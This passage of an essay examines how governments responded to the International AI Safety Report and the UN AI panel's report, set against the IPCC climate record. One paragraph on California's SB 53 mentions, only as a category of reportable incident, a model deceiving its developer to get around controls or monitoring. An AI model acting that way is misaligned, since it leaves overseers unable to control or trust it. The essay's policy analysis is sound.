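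One clause in the New Delhi text comes close to giving a reason for waiting. Signatories wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". In Seoul, ministers had paired their request for more data with a commitment to prevention, but the New Delhi signatories left prevention mostly to industry. eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) calls the tone cautious. The signatories did not attribute their caution to a dispute among experts, and they could have written the same clause if every expert had agreed that the evidence was limited.

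The fact that nobody cited "some experts" as an excuse for inaction is weaker evidence than it first seems, because a government can ignore a report without quoting it. Governments need excuses mainly when somebody is pressing them to act, and the hosts of the Paris and New Delhi summits were not.

### The United States and the 2026 edition

Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition named, did not respond to a journalist's request for comment, and nobody has publicly explained the US decision.

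At least two explanations are plausible. American officials may have disliked something in the text, or they may have been leaving international arrangements in general. The United States had withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, which supports the second explanation. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, also said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*).

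But the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration that same week, so it was still willing to endorse an international text on AI if the text was voluntary and suited its policy. The safety report is also non-binding, and it makes no policy recommendations. It is therefore somewhat more likely than the withdrawals alone would suggest that the United States objected to the report's content, or at least to its emphasis on risk. This is still a guess, and the comments American officials made on the drafts would be better evidence than the texts they signed.

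The United States declined to back the report, which counts against the argument that reporting disagreement makes a text easier for governments to support. Backing it would have committed the country to very little, since governments approve no part of the text and the report described opposing views on loss of control. Other governments may have stayed because of these features, however. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of the panel for that edition.

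### Laws and codes

Summit declarations are a poor measure of the report's influence because they rarely require anyone to act. Its influence on law is less common but more interesting. Much of the evidence for it comes from *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a private discussion among policy specialists in July 2026. The paper does not name the speakers, and its accounts are second-hand.

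According to one summary, the incident reporting rules in SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, draw on the International AI Safety Report and the state's own report on frontier AI policy. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident, two of which concern control. One is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

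These provisions concern loss of control, the risk that experts dispute most, but the case for them does not depend on which side is right. A legislator who thinks loss of control will never happen can still vote for a duty to report it, since they would expect nobody to have to file a report. If it does happen, the state gets evidence, which is why Casper and colleagues recommended policies of this kind. The law therefore shows that officials can use more than what experts agree on, though providing the required information costs companies much less than a restriction on development would.

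Participants in the discussion also noted that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and are shaping China's work on tracking risks. Officials can use this classification without knowing how likely any of the risks are, which may be why it spreads easily between countries, but it is neither an agreed finding nor a reported disagreement. Participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of AI with human-level general abilities. If some officials in Beijing are waiting for such evidence, this is the closest example in the discussion of the delay that critics of reporting disagreement fear, though nobody attributed it to the report.

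Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to assessing loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The drafters included loss of control even though experts disagreed about how likely it was. It is hard to tell how much the safety report influenced them, because Bengio chaired one of the working groups that wrote the code and could have raised the same concerns without the report.

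### What governments did with agreed findings on climate

The IPCC's first assessment, completed in August 1990, is the strongest example in favor of reporting agreed findings. The IPCC said it was certain that human emissions were substantially increasing the concentrations of greenhouse gases, and that this would warm the planet. That December, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a treaty, and governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, 21 months after the assessment. The interim AI safety report is now 29 months old, and governments are not close to adopting a comparable treaty on AI.

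However, the scientists who wrote the 1990 report had not agreed on everything important. They did not expect to detect the stronger greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations for at least another decade. Governments addressed this in the treaty by agreeing, under Article 3, that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason for postponing" precautionary measures. The ministers in Seoul took a similar position on AI, but in a political statement rather than a treaty.

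The convention also shows that governments can easily ignore a finding that nobody disputes if acting on it is expensive. They accepted the science but did not accept binding limits on their emissions. Developed countries agreed only to a goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade, and global emissions kept rising.

In 2018, governments disagreed over how to receive a report they had requested. Their delegates approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming line by line in October. The report found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. At the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, that December, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it.

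Because the Katowice conference needed consensus, four governments were enough to block the word "welcome". Negotiators instead welcomed the report's "timely completion", which praised the authors for finishing but did not endorse their findings. In Seoul, ministers had used the verb "note" for the interim AI report, apparently without dispute. The Katowice report presented agreed findings, yet it caused a more public dispute than the Seoul report, which presented disagreement, probably because more depended on the Katowice findings.

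The argument over the verb was a poor guide to what governments did at home. The UK asked its climate advisers to reconsider its emissions target in light of the 1.5°C report, and in June 2019 Parliament legislated for net zero emissions by 2050. Similarly, the AI report's absence from the Paris and New Delhi declarations does not show that national officials ignored it. California's legislators may have used it more than the delegates in New Delhi did.

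### The Geneva dialogue of July 2026

Unlike the safety report, the UN panel's first report had the advantage of a meeting arranged partly to discuss it. The General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution. All 193 UN member states had a seat at the Dialogue's first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel presented its report in plenary. By contrast, each host of an AI summit can decide how much attention to give the safety report.

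Tanner and colleagues report that several participants in their discussion thought the dialogue had gone fairly well. These participants thought the panel had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Others found the session abstract and could not see what would follow from it. An official with an agreed text on AI could evidently talk about safety in general terms, but the participants did not identify any government decision that resulted from the panel's findings.

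Many governments came to the session with other priorities. The organisers had consulted on the agenda for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The panel published its report on 1 July, too late to affect these rankings. At the session, the American and EU representatives took positions that were already familiar before the panel published anything. The American representative emphasised adoption and economic growth, and the EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

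The participants in July also saw growing agreement on AI risks across international meetings, which they credited partly to the safety report and the UN panel's report together. The shared concerns they mentioned include lost jobs, biosecurity, individual autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. Loss of control is not on the list. Agreement among experts may not explain which concerns officials share, since economists disagree about jobs in both reports.

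### Why the record cannot isolate the format

Comparing the climate record with the AI record cannot show how much the format matters, because too many other things differ. Governments set up the IPCC and then approved its findings, whereas the UK commissioned the safety report and nobody approves it. Negotiators had almost two years to turn the 1990 assessment into a convention, while the summit hosts had days or weeks to act on the safety report. The subjects also differ, because every country emits greenhouse gases and so every government has something to offer in a climate negotiation.

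Most governments have little leverage in negotiations over advanced AI. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Perrigo in New Delhi that companies build these systems almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. A minister in Nairobi could fully accept an agreed finding on loss of control and still be unable to do much about it. A government in Washington that rejects global rules can ignore the finding, even if the experts word it firmly.

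Comparing subjects within the safety report removes some of these problems, because the authors, the commissioning government and the date are the same. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on AI-generated media robust and the evidence on loss of control contested. In June 2026, the leaders of the G7 countries called for coordinated action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' other discussions of AI were about supply chains, sharing information on incidents, and infrastructure. One would expect this if governments act on agreed findings and neglect disputed ones.

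But the two subjects also differ in ways unrelated to expert agreement. Abuse material has identifiable victims today, and no politician loses votes by opposing it. The Californian law and the European code show that officials will also act on loss of control when the measure is modest, such as requiring a report or a risk assessment. They have not yet had to decide on a precaution that costs billions and makes sense only if the worried experts are right.
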